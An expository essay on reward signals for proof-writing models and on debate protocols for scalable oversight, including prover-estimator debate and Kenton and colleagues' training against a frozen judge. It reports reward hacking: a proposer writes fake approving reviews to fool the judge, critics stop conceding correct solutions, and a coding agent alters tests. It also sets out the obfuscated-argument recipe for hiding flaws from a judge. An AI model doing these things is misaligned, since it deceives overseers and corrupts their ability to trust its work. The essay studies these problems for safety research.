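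The same researchers also built an automatic grader that does see a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades over 30 problems for each of 14 models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the experts' averages. This is enough to rank models, because averaging largely cancels out errors on individual proofs. But training uses the grade of each proof, so the errors don't cancel in the same way. The grader sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and sometimes graded correct but unconventional proofs too harshly. If its grades were used as a reward, a proposer would learn to hide gaps in the overall argument and avoid original methods. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system that searches for proofs, recommends treating any divergence between this grader and human experts as a possible sign of reward hacking.

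The models in IMO-GradingBench date from 2025, but newer ones have not closed the gap. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA olympiad, producing 48 proofs graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

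| Graders | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two human experts with each other | 0.76 |
| Models with a reference solution and marking scheme | below 0.70 |
| Models with neither | at most 0.53 |

Of the four models with detailed error reports, three graded too generously, by an average of between 1.4 and 2.2 points out of 7. The sample is small, and inserted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. But the drop without a reference solution suggests that grading may be less reliable in research mathematics, which has no official solutions or marking schemes.

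Human graders are inconsistent too. The two experts in this study gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. For research-level problems, *IMProofBench* (2025) reports that graders agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons on a scale from 0 to 3. A verifier trained on such grades learns some of this noise, and its measured accuracy can't rise much above the agreement between the experts. DeepSeek's three-point scale probably reduces the problem, since experts who disagree over whether a proof deserves a 5 or a 6 could both give it 0.5.

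Ospanov and colleagues also tried a method that resembles debate. A model wrote a defence of each of the eight possible grades, then acted as judge and repeatedly rated how fair those grades were, concentrating on the most promising ones. This helped the weaker graders most. Compared with a majority vote over 16 separate gradings, it raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The defences refer to the official solution, so the method can't yet be used without one.

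### Newer trained graders

Training can improve a grader, but the gain may depend on what the grader is given. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on solutions in which another model had inserted errors. With a reference solution and marking scheme, the smaller model's kappa on such solutions rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger one's from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, the trained models reached only 0.07 and 0.06, little better than chance. The models were small and graded without first writing out their reasoning, so this doesn't refute DeepSeek's approach, but it suggests that some trained graders learn to compare a proof with an official solution more than to find errors unaided.

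Other developers choose an existing model as the grader. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a very small model to write proofs, compared candidate graders by the advantages they produced. An advantage measures how much better or worse a proof scores than other attempts at the same problem. Training uses these relative scores, so a grader that is equally generous to every attempt does no harm. The project chose GPT-OSS-20B, which matched the alternatives at a much lower cost. It graded with a marking scheme, and adding a reference proof made it slightly less accurate. Marking schemes are practical for contest problems, but someone has to write one for every problem in the training set.

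Moshkov and colleagues provide some of the most detailed figures on how graders perform. They compared the original Nemotron 3 Ultra with two versions they had trained further. They fine-tuned one on about 415,000 examples, most of them assessments of proofs, and trained the other by reinforcement learning to write proofs. All three graded each of 300 proofs eight times without a reference solution, and a proof passed only if it received enough perfect grades. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided which proofs were correct.

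| Graders | Perfect grades required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| The same two models | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The sample contained many difficult proofs, so the rates would be different for ordinary ones. Moshkov and colleagues chose the strict rule in the third row for their IMO system because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it. In training, the same rule would give most correct proofs no reward, leaving the proposer with few successes to learn from.

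Even this rule accepted a proof that the jury gave 0 points. The proof relied on an invalid claim about symmetry, and its conclusion has an explicit counterexample. All three versions of Nemotron had given it eight perfect grades, so a stricter vote among them would not have rejected it. The IMO results suggest that such errors are not limited to one family of models. The system's own graders and the outside jury both estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from two problems on which the submitted proofs had earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based grading. Using another company's model as the grader therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

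### Formal proof as the reward

Mathematicians can avoid a learned grader by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Lean would reject the divisibility proof at the claim about the factor of 8, however convincing the surrounding text is. Shao and colleagues mention two systems built on formal proof: AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at IMO 2024, and Seed-Prover, which solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025.

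The checker establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose someone translating the divisibility problem mistakenly requires n to be both odd and even. No number is both, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. A proposer would earn the full reward without proving anything about odd numbers. People can guard against this by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

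OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of formal checking. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two built on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

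A formal checker easily catches sign errors that a person might overlook. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable. But he is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof and thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A learned grader, with the blind spots described above, or a human expert would have to check those results. By contrast, the model formalised every argument in OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

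A Lean proof also doesn't verify the text published alongside it. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the written argument has not been formally checked. A training reward based only on the Lean code would not score the written argument.

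## Prover-estimator debate: rewards derived from a theorem

Lean can check every step of a proof, however long, but a person judging an argument in ordinary language can check only a few. In recursive debate, the debaters choose which ones. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims, the critic disputes one of them, and the proposer splits that one, until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide. Whoever is right about that claim wins the whole debate. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example works this way. Their PSPACE theorem assumes optimal play, so the critic always disputes a false subclaim if there is one, but a real critic may know that one of the subclaims is false without knowing which.

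### Flaws that neither side can find

OpenAI's debate team ran into this problem with human debaters. According to the project's first *Writeup*, two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it before a judge who found it confusing. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The honest debater defended the right answer, and the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. Splitting arguments into explicit claims made dodging harder, and cross-examination made it harder to exploit vague wording.

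These repairs left a more basic problem unsolved. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

For example, fast tests can show that a number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a very large number on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on this. Suppose both debaters know from such a test that a certain 600-digit number is composite, but the proposer claims it is prime. The proposer divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify a false one in every round, it would have to find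 a factor.

A critic that guesses will usually dispute a true claim and lose. If each of three rounds offers ten subclaims and only one is false, the critic will find the flaw in one debate out of 1,000. The proposer wins the other 999, although it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. A debater defending a false answer F picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "A implies F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting claims will still be false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and the debater never needs to know which one is false.

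A judge can't safely distrust every argument of this shape, because honest arguments can look the same. In both cases, one debater presents a long chain of steps and calls it sound, while the other objects that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring argument would fool a judge for long, since an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. They could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and the honest arguments they wrote for comparison were also long, with around 30 steps in a tree less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

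They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. The argument must either be short enough or be so robust that many of its steps would have to be wrong for it to be wrong.

### Writing the whole argument out

A reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts, so each could quote unsupported passages from the other's argument. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

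*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* develops a protocol of this kind and proves guarantees for it. Suppose solving a problem takes T steps. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out all T steps, the critic names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A wrong answer must contain a wrong step, and an honest critic can find it by redoing the work. The honest debater's effort grows as T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

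The factoring trick fails under these rules because the proposer would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which no computer could finish.

Another version of the protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes the prediction, human raters read the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

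This version works only if small errors in such predictions have a limited effect on the final result. It can be used to average many survey answers, because one wrong answer hardly changes the average, but not to determine whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because one wrong answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements still doesn't depend on T, but it is large. With the paper's constants, a disputed matter of opinion would need millions of ratings. The constants were probably chosen to make the proof easy, and a practical version would use far fewer ratings.

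The main drawback is how much the proposer must write. A proposer that submits a large change to a program would have to document how and why every line works, in enough detail to answer any objection. Recursive debate avoids this because the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. The paper leaves open whether some protocol could keep that advantage and still give the honest debater a feasible way to win.

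### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes such a protocol. The proposer is called the prover, and an estimator replaces the critic. The estimator only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the flaw. The prover then has to find a probability that is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano had already learned that debaters who state probabilities need a reward that discourages exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. One debater says 98% and the other exaggerates, saying 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 when the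 event happens and loses 5.3 when it doesn't, for an average loss of about 0.09.

Prover-estimator debate uses bets instead. It goes as follows for a yes-or-no question:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. This is the first claim under debate.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines how the claim follows from them, for example that all of them must be true.
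3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account how the earlier ones came out. A random draw with that probability settles whether the subclaim counts as true. The rule then turns the draws into a result for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d splits, the prover bets on the remaining claim as before, and a person decides whether that claim is true.

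The prover's rewards are:

initial reward = rᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer, and 0 otherwise

reward in round k = rᵏ × direction × (result − p)

reward in the last round = direction × (human verdict − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The direction is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high, and 0 if it accepted p. The rounds count down from d to 1. The prover receives the sum of these rewards and the estimator receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum. Since r is less than 1, the possible rewards grow as the debate approaches the human verdict.

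Only the last line uses a human verdict. The earlier rounds test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 0.8 for the claim. A prover that said 0.3 was too low earns 0.5 × rᵏ on average.

### One false subclaim in ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither side has any idea which. In ordinary recursive debate, the critic would have to guess. Here the estimator rates the claim at 0 and each subclaim at 0.9. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim and a person then judges it. The prover's reward in that round is:

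| | Subclaim is true (9 in 10) | Subclaim is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover calls 0.9 too low | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Prover calls 0.9 too high | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neither bet gains anything on average. If the prover splits the chosen subclaim into ten more in the same way, the estimator can rate each of those at 0.99, and bets on those ratings also gain nothing on average.

The estimator's probabilities also have to reflect that exactly one subclaim is false. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, all of them would come out true about 35% of the time, and a prover that had called the rating of 0 too low would gain from the inconsistency. So the estimator answers in sequence, and after nine subclaims have come out true, it gives the tenth a probability of 0.

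The prover can gain reward if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. Suppose the prover has reason to think that a particular subclaim is true with probability 0.4, and the estimator has given it 0.9. The prover then earns 0.5 on average by calling the estimate too high. The estimator therefore has to match the prover's knowledge, but it doesn't need to solve problems that the prover can't solve either.

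### What the theorem guarantees

Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest prover. For any fixed prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below this limit:

prover's average reward < rᵈ⁺¹ × (share of questions answered correctly) + η

Trainers can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller margin requires a larger estimator. The matching guarantee, completeness, is that an honest prover can earn at least rᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable in a sense explained below.

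For example, with r = 0.5 and three splits, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 0.0625 per debate. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can be limited to 0.05 plus the margin, and training would respond to that small difference.

The proof of soundness constructs the estimator in stages. It starts with equal probabilities for all outcomes and looks for a betting rule, based on a small number of calls to the prover, that would earn more than a set amount. It then adjusts the probabilities to reduce that gain and looks for another rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. After that, the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth well enough to profit.

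This construction has limited practical value. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry it out. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. The bound on the estimator's size also grows in proportion to 8^q, because the estimator has to represent every combination of true and false subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only when a claim is split into a few subclaims.

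The order of commitment also matters. The prover commits first, because the estimator is built to fit a particular prover. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, as in prover-verifier games, except that in those games the verifier had to commit first. At this equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that honest, stable arguments are available for nearly all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this order in training by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

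### Correct arguments that the estimator can defeat

An argument is stable if moderate doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability leads to an error of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion's probability. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

Suppose a true conclusion is supported by ten true subclaims. If the conclusion needs all ten, an estimator can give each a probability of 0.9, treat exactly one as false, and give the conclusion a probability of 0. Errors of 0.1 in the subclaims then produce an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is 10. If any six of the ten are enough, at least five must be false for the argument to fail. When each subclaim has a 0.1 probability of being false, that happens at most 20% of the time, so ρ is 2.

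The next table shows what happens if the trainers set ρ to 2 and allow one split. The prover answers yes in every row and bets as well as it can. "Doubtful" ratings are 0 for the claim and 0.9 for each subclaim.

| Claim and argument | Estimator's ratings | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True, either argument | Correct | 0.25 |
| True, six of ten subclaims needed | Doubtful | at least 0.50 |
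| True, all ten needed | Doubtful | 0.10 |
| False, all ten needed, one false | Doubtful | 0 |

In the second row, the estimator's ratings for the subclaims imply that the conclusion is true at least 80% of the time, which contradicts its rating of 0. In the third row, its ratings are consistent, and the prover receives only the 0.1 from the human verdict. The estimator loses less by doubting a correct argument than it would by accepting it, so completeness fails. The protocol has trouble preventing this because the same ratings are exactly right when the argument is obfuscated and false, as the last row shows.

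Trainers could set ρ to 10 instead. An honest estimator would then concede only 0.01, and it would lose 0.1 by doubting the correct argument. But the honest prover's guaranteed reward would also fall to 0.01, and each further split would divide it by ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ. For three splits, that is on the order of 8 debates when ρ is 2 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. A critic that guessed would also need 1,000. The protocol is therefore no better than guessing when the conclusion depends on every subclaim. It helps to the extent that the conclusion would still hold if some subclaims were false.

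Mathematical proofs fail this test most clearly, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole. Conclusions drawn from many noisy studies are more likely to pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. They also point out that the condition is needed only for completeness, so an unstable argument may deprive an honest prover of its reward but doesn't help a dishonest one.

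That makes the protocol safer than ordinary recursive debate, but possibly much less useful. Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments about physics tended to be long and to depend on most of their steps. If that is typical, the stability condition excludes many of the questions that made obfuscation a problem.

The stability condition also changed when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem, in a version dated 23 July 2026. The earlier theorem required that if every probability was wrong by less than ε, the result was wrong by less than ε/2. This condition compared the probabilities one at a time, each given the outcomes before it, so it did not account for estimators whose doubts about different subclaims are correlated. For example, an estimator might give a 10% chance to all ten subclaims being false together. Each rating is then wrong by only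 0.1, but so is the conclusion, even if one true subclaim would have been enough to support it.

The corrected condition covers linked doubts, so ρ must be at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, and errors may grow with each split instead of shrinking. To match, the rewards now grow by a factor of exactly ρ from one round to the next. The proof of completeness relies on this factor. An estimator that starts with a false rating can reduce its error by at most a factor of ρ per split, while the rewards grow by the same factor, so it can't avoid the penalty by moving gradually towards the truth.

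### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models. The prover and estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They debated whether an answer to a QuALITY question was correct. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. They checked claims several times and decided by majority vote.

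Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise the Brier score, the squared gap between its probability and the label from these models, rather than giving it the negative of the prover's reward. They updated the estimator in each of up to 100 iterations and the prover in every fifth one. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for arguments that led to correct answers.

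Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions were no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator rated all of them close to 0.5.

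According to the paper's abstract, the agents converged on degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The measurements are evidence of uninformative play but not of much exploitation. The prover received only about 20 updates, one every five iterations, and barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator.

The set-up also differed from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

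- The theorem assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly. A model with a billion parameters can't do this reliably for questions about stories several thousand words long.
- The theorem allows the estimator more computation than the prover. Guan and Hou gave it more updates, but the two models were the same size.
- The theorem requires the argument itself to be stable. Guan and Hou tried to meet this requirement by taking a majority vote over repeated checks of the final claim, which reduces noise in the verdict but doesn't make the argument depend any less on single subclaims.
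- In the theorem, a person judges only the last claim, and the consistency checks supply the other rewards. Guan and Hou used the verdict on the last claim to label the claims above it too. Such labels can be wrong, because a claim may be false even though one of its subclaims is true.

Replacing the zero-sum reward with the Brier score is probably the least important difference. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator that minimised it perfectly would also leave the prover no profitable bets. An imperfect estimator could do well on most subclaims but badly on those the prover chooses, which the zero-sum reward would penalise more heavily.

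Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol, but they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not just to scale. The experiment can't establish this, because models this weak might have failed under almost any rules. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates as limitations. They also had no measure of obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. But their broader concern is reasonable, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the estimator it describes.

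The experiment shows which skills the models need before they can learn anything from the rewards. Guan and Hou suggest first making sure the labels are reliable, then selecting coherent arguments, then training the estimator on those alone, and only then training the two models against each other.

### From a good reward to an honest system

Even if these difficulties were solved and a debate reward reliably favoured correct answers, developers would still need a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that the trained system is safe to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues refer to a 2025 sketch by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of a safety case based on debate, which combines theoretical and empirical evidence. According to Guan and Hou, the proposal is to fine-tune a pretrained language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements. Brown-Cohen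 and colleagues regard their theorem as a contribution to the theoretical part and write that the full case still "has a lot more holes to fill".

One gap is that training may not produce models at the equilibrium. An average reward close to rᵈ⁺¹ would be good evidence that the prover mostly answers correctly if the estimator is well trained, but a prover facing a weak estimator could earn the same reward with wrong answers by betting on the estimator's mistakes. Developers would therefore need independent evidence that the estimator is strong. They could, for example, train new provers only to beat it, much as Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers.

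The human verdicts at the end of each debate also have to be right. Random errors matter less because they tend to average out. But if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, a prover can steer debates towards such claims, and every reward that depends on them will favour the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these systematic errors as an open problem. They also mention one that would remain even with perfect verdicts, which is that a prover can split a claim in many ways and could hide information in its choice of subclaims.

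The theorem is also about averages. The rewards correlate with correctness over the training questions, but the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. A system that answers 99.9% of questions correctly may be safe where people can find and undo mistakes, but may not be where one false answer could cause serious harm, especially if the system can recognise when lying would matter most. If the questions change once the system is in use, the average from training no longer applies. Developers would have to show that the system stays honest on the new questions, or keep training it as they arise.

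Finally, a model can answer a question correctly without being fully honest. If a model recommends a plan because of its consequences, Barnes and Christiano wanted it to tell people what those consequences are. But a debate about whether the plan will raise profits can reward a truthful yes even if no one mentions that the plan is illegal. The reward applies only to the question the trainers ask, so a safety case would also have to explain how people will know which questions to ask.

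## Training debaters against a frozen language-model judge

Guan and Hou's models were too weak to learn much from any debate reward. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training runs with far more capable models and a simpler game. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds to the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The researchers never updated the judge, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

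### The reward and the training step

The judge reads the whole exchange and votes for one side. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight votes for each debate. If v of them go to the proposer, the rewards are:

r = v / 8

proposer's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r − penalty for excess length

Averaging several of the judge's votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.18. Averaging can't remove the judge's consistent errors, because all eight votes come from the same model.

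The length penalty is proportional to the number of words over the critic's limit. A debater that doesn't write out its hidden reasoning in the required form receives −1 in place of its whole reward, and a proposer that doesn't mark its final answer also gets a negative reward. Penalizing one debater doesn't raise the other's reward, so the game is constant-sum only while both follow the rules.

One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debating roles, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems, split evenly between training and validation, resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems alone. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

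For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it. The judge scores each critique, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. If the program picks the solution, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each. A solution's reward therefore depends partly on which critique the model happened to write for it.

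### Peak accuracy and what came after it

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. One used a judge that read the solution without a critique, and the other used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading a debate | 74.7% |
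| Correct answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR, gaining 2.1 of 4.7 points. That percentage is uncertain because RLVR had only one run. If RLVR's true peak were a point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were a point lower, 57%. The comparison between debate and the judge alone is firmer, with four runs against three. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

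With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The researchers consider the period after the peak more important, and they are probably right, because someone training on questions without known answers can't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop.

To follow the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between verdicts and truth. Let a be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, b the incorrect ones it accepts, c the correct ones it rejects and d the incorrect ones it rejects. Then:

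MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The following invented figures for 100 solutions show how the reward can rise while the MCC falls:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 70 | 68 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 | 66 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 9 | 24 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.90 |
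| MCC | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The MCC declined steadily with the judge alone but held steady for much longer with debate. Debate took more steps to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

Both debaters can keep changing while the win rate stays steady, so Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from different stages of one training run. Later proposers did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points neither role clearly improved, and there was no sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

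### How the proposer exploited the judge

Researchers already knew that a model can over-optimise a flawed reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws for this effect in 2023, using reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training prevents it.

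Without an opponent, the proposer learned to write approving remarks into its solutions, as if the judge or a critic had already checked them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

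In one late example, a boss places letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile, one at a time and in numerical order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumes that letter 9 always comes next. Each of the first seven letters is then either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. Each set of k remaining letters from the first seven therefore allows k + 2 orders, and adding these up over all 128 sets gives 704. The proposer follows its wrong answer with imaginary reviews in which nobody finds a mistake, and the judge repeats the faulty steps and accepts the answer.

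Such tricks can spread easily between problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, RLVR's gains carried over much less well to the validation set, while the rewards from the judge still carried over fairly well. They suggest that a language model's exploitable errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

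Kenton and colleagues mainly worry about how such lessons affect the model's wider behaviour. In their example, a coding agent earns reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. If training often rewards actions like this, the agent might come to act as though the ends justify the means in other settings too.

With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop the same behaviour, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. One debate shows the critic working as intended. The proposer was minimising an expression, and its method needed a certain cubic equation to have three positive roots. It took the smallest value that met a necessary condition for this and assumed the expression could reach it. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the equation has only one real root at that value, and the judge ruled against the proposer.

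Two simpler changes to the judge's task didn't help. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer exploited the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. A critic seems to help in a way that making solutions easier to read does not, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't know exactly how debate keeps the judge reliable.

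### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

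The collapse makes sense because, if the critic wins every vote, r is 0 for good and bad solutions alike, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. Limiting the length of critiques keeps some difference between the rewards for good and bad solutions. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and found similar accuracy with each, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

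The 100-word limit applied only to what the judge could read. The critic could reason privately at any length, so it might find a subtle error but be unable to explain it within the limit. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback, and they consider it the default outcome of debate training that unrestricted players exploit the judge. They also tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this did no better than the judge alone.

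A word limit is a crude fix for one known bias. Trainers without labels can still see win rates, so they would notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but they would find it much harder to notice one that wins a normal share with bad arguments.

Even with the limit, many critiques were poor. Some identified steps that the proposer had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem, for example whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. According to Kenton and colleagues, critics also resorted to bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. Most runs used a prompt that told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but its reward of 1 − r is zero when it agrees with the solution and the judge believes it, and late in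 training it rarely conceded. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues mostly don't worry about whether the critic is honest, because they discard it after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. The comparison is fair as long as true objections persuade the judge more than false ones. Otherwise, training doesn't reward the critic for finding true objections.

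### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

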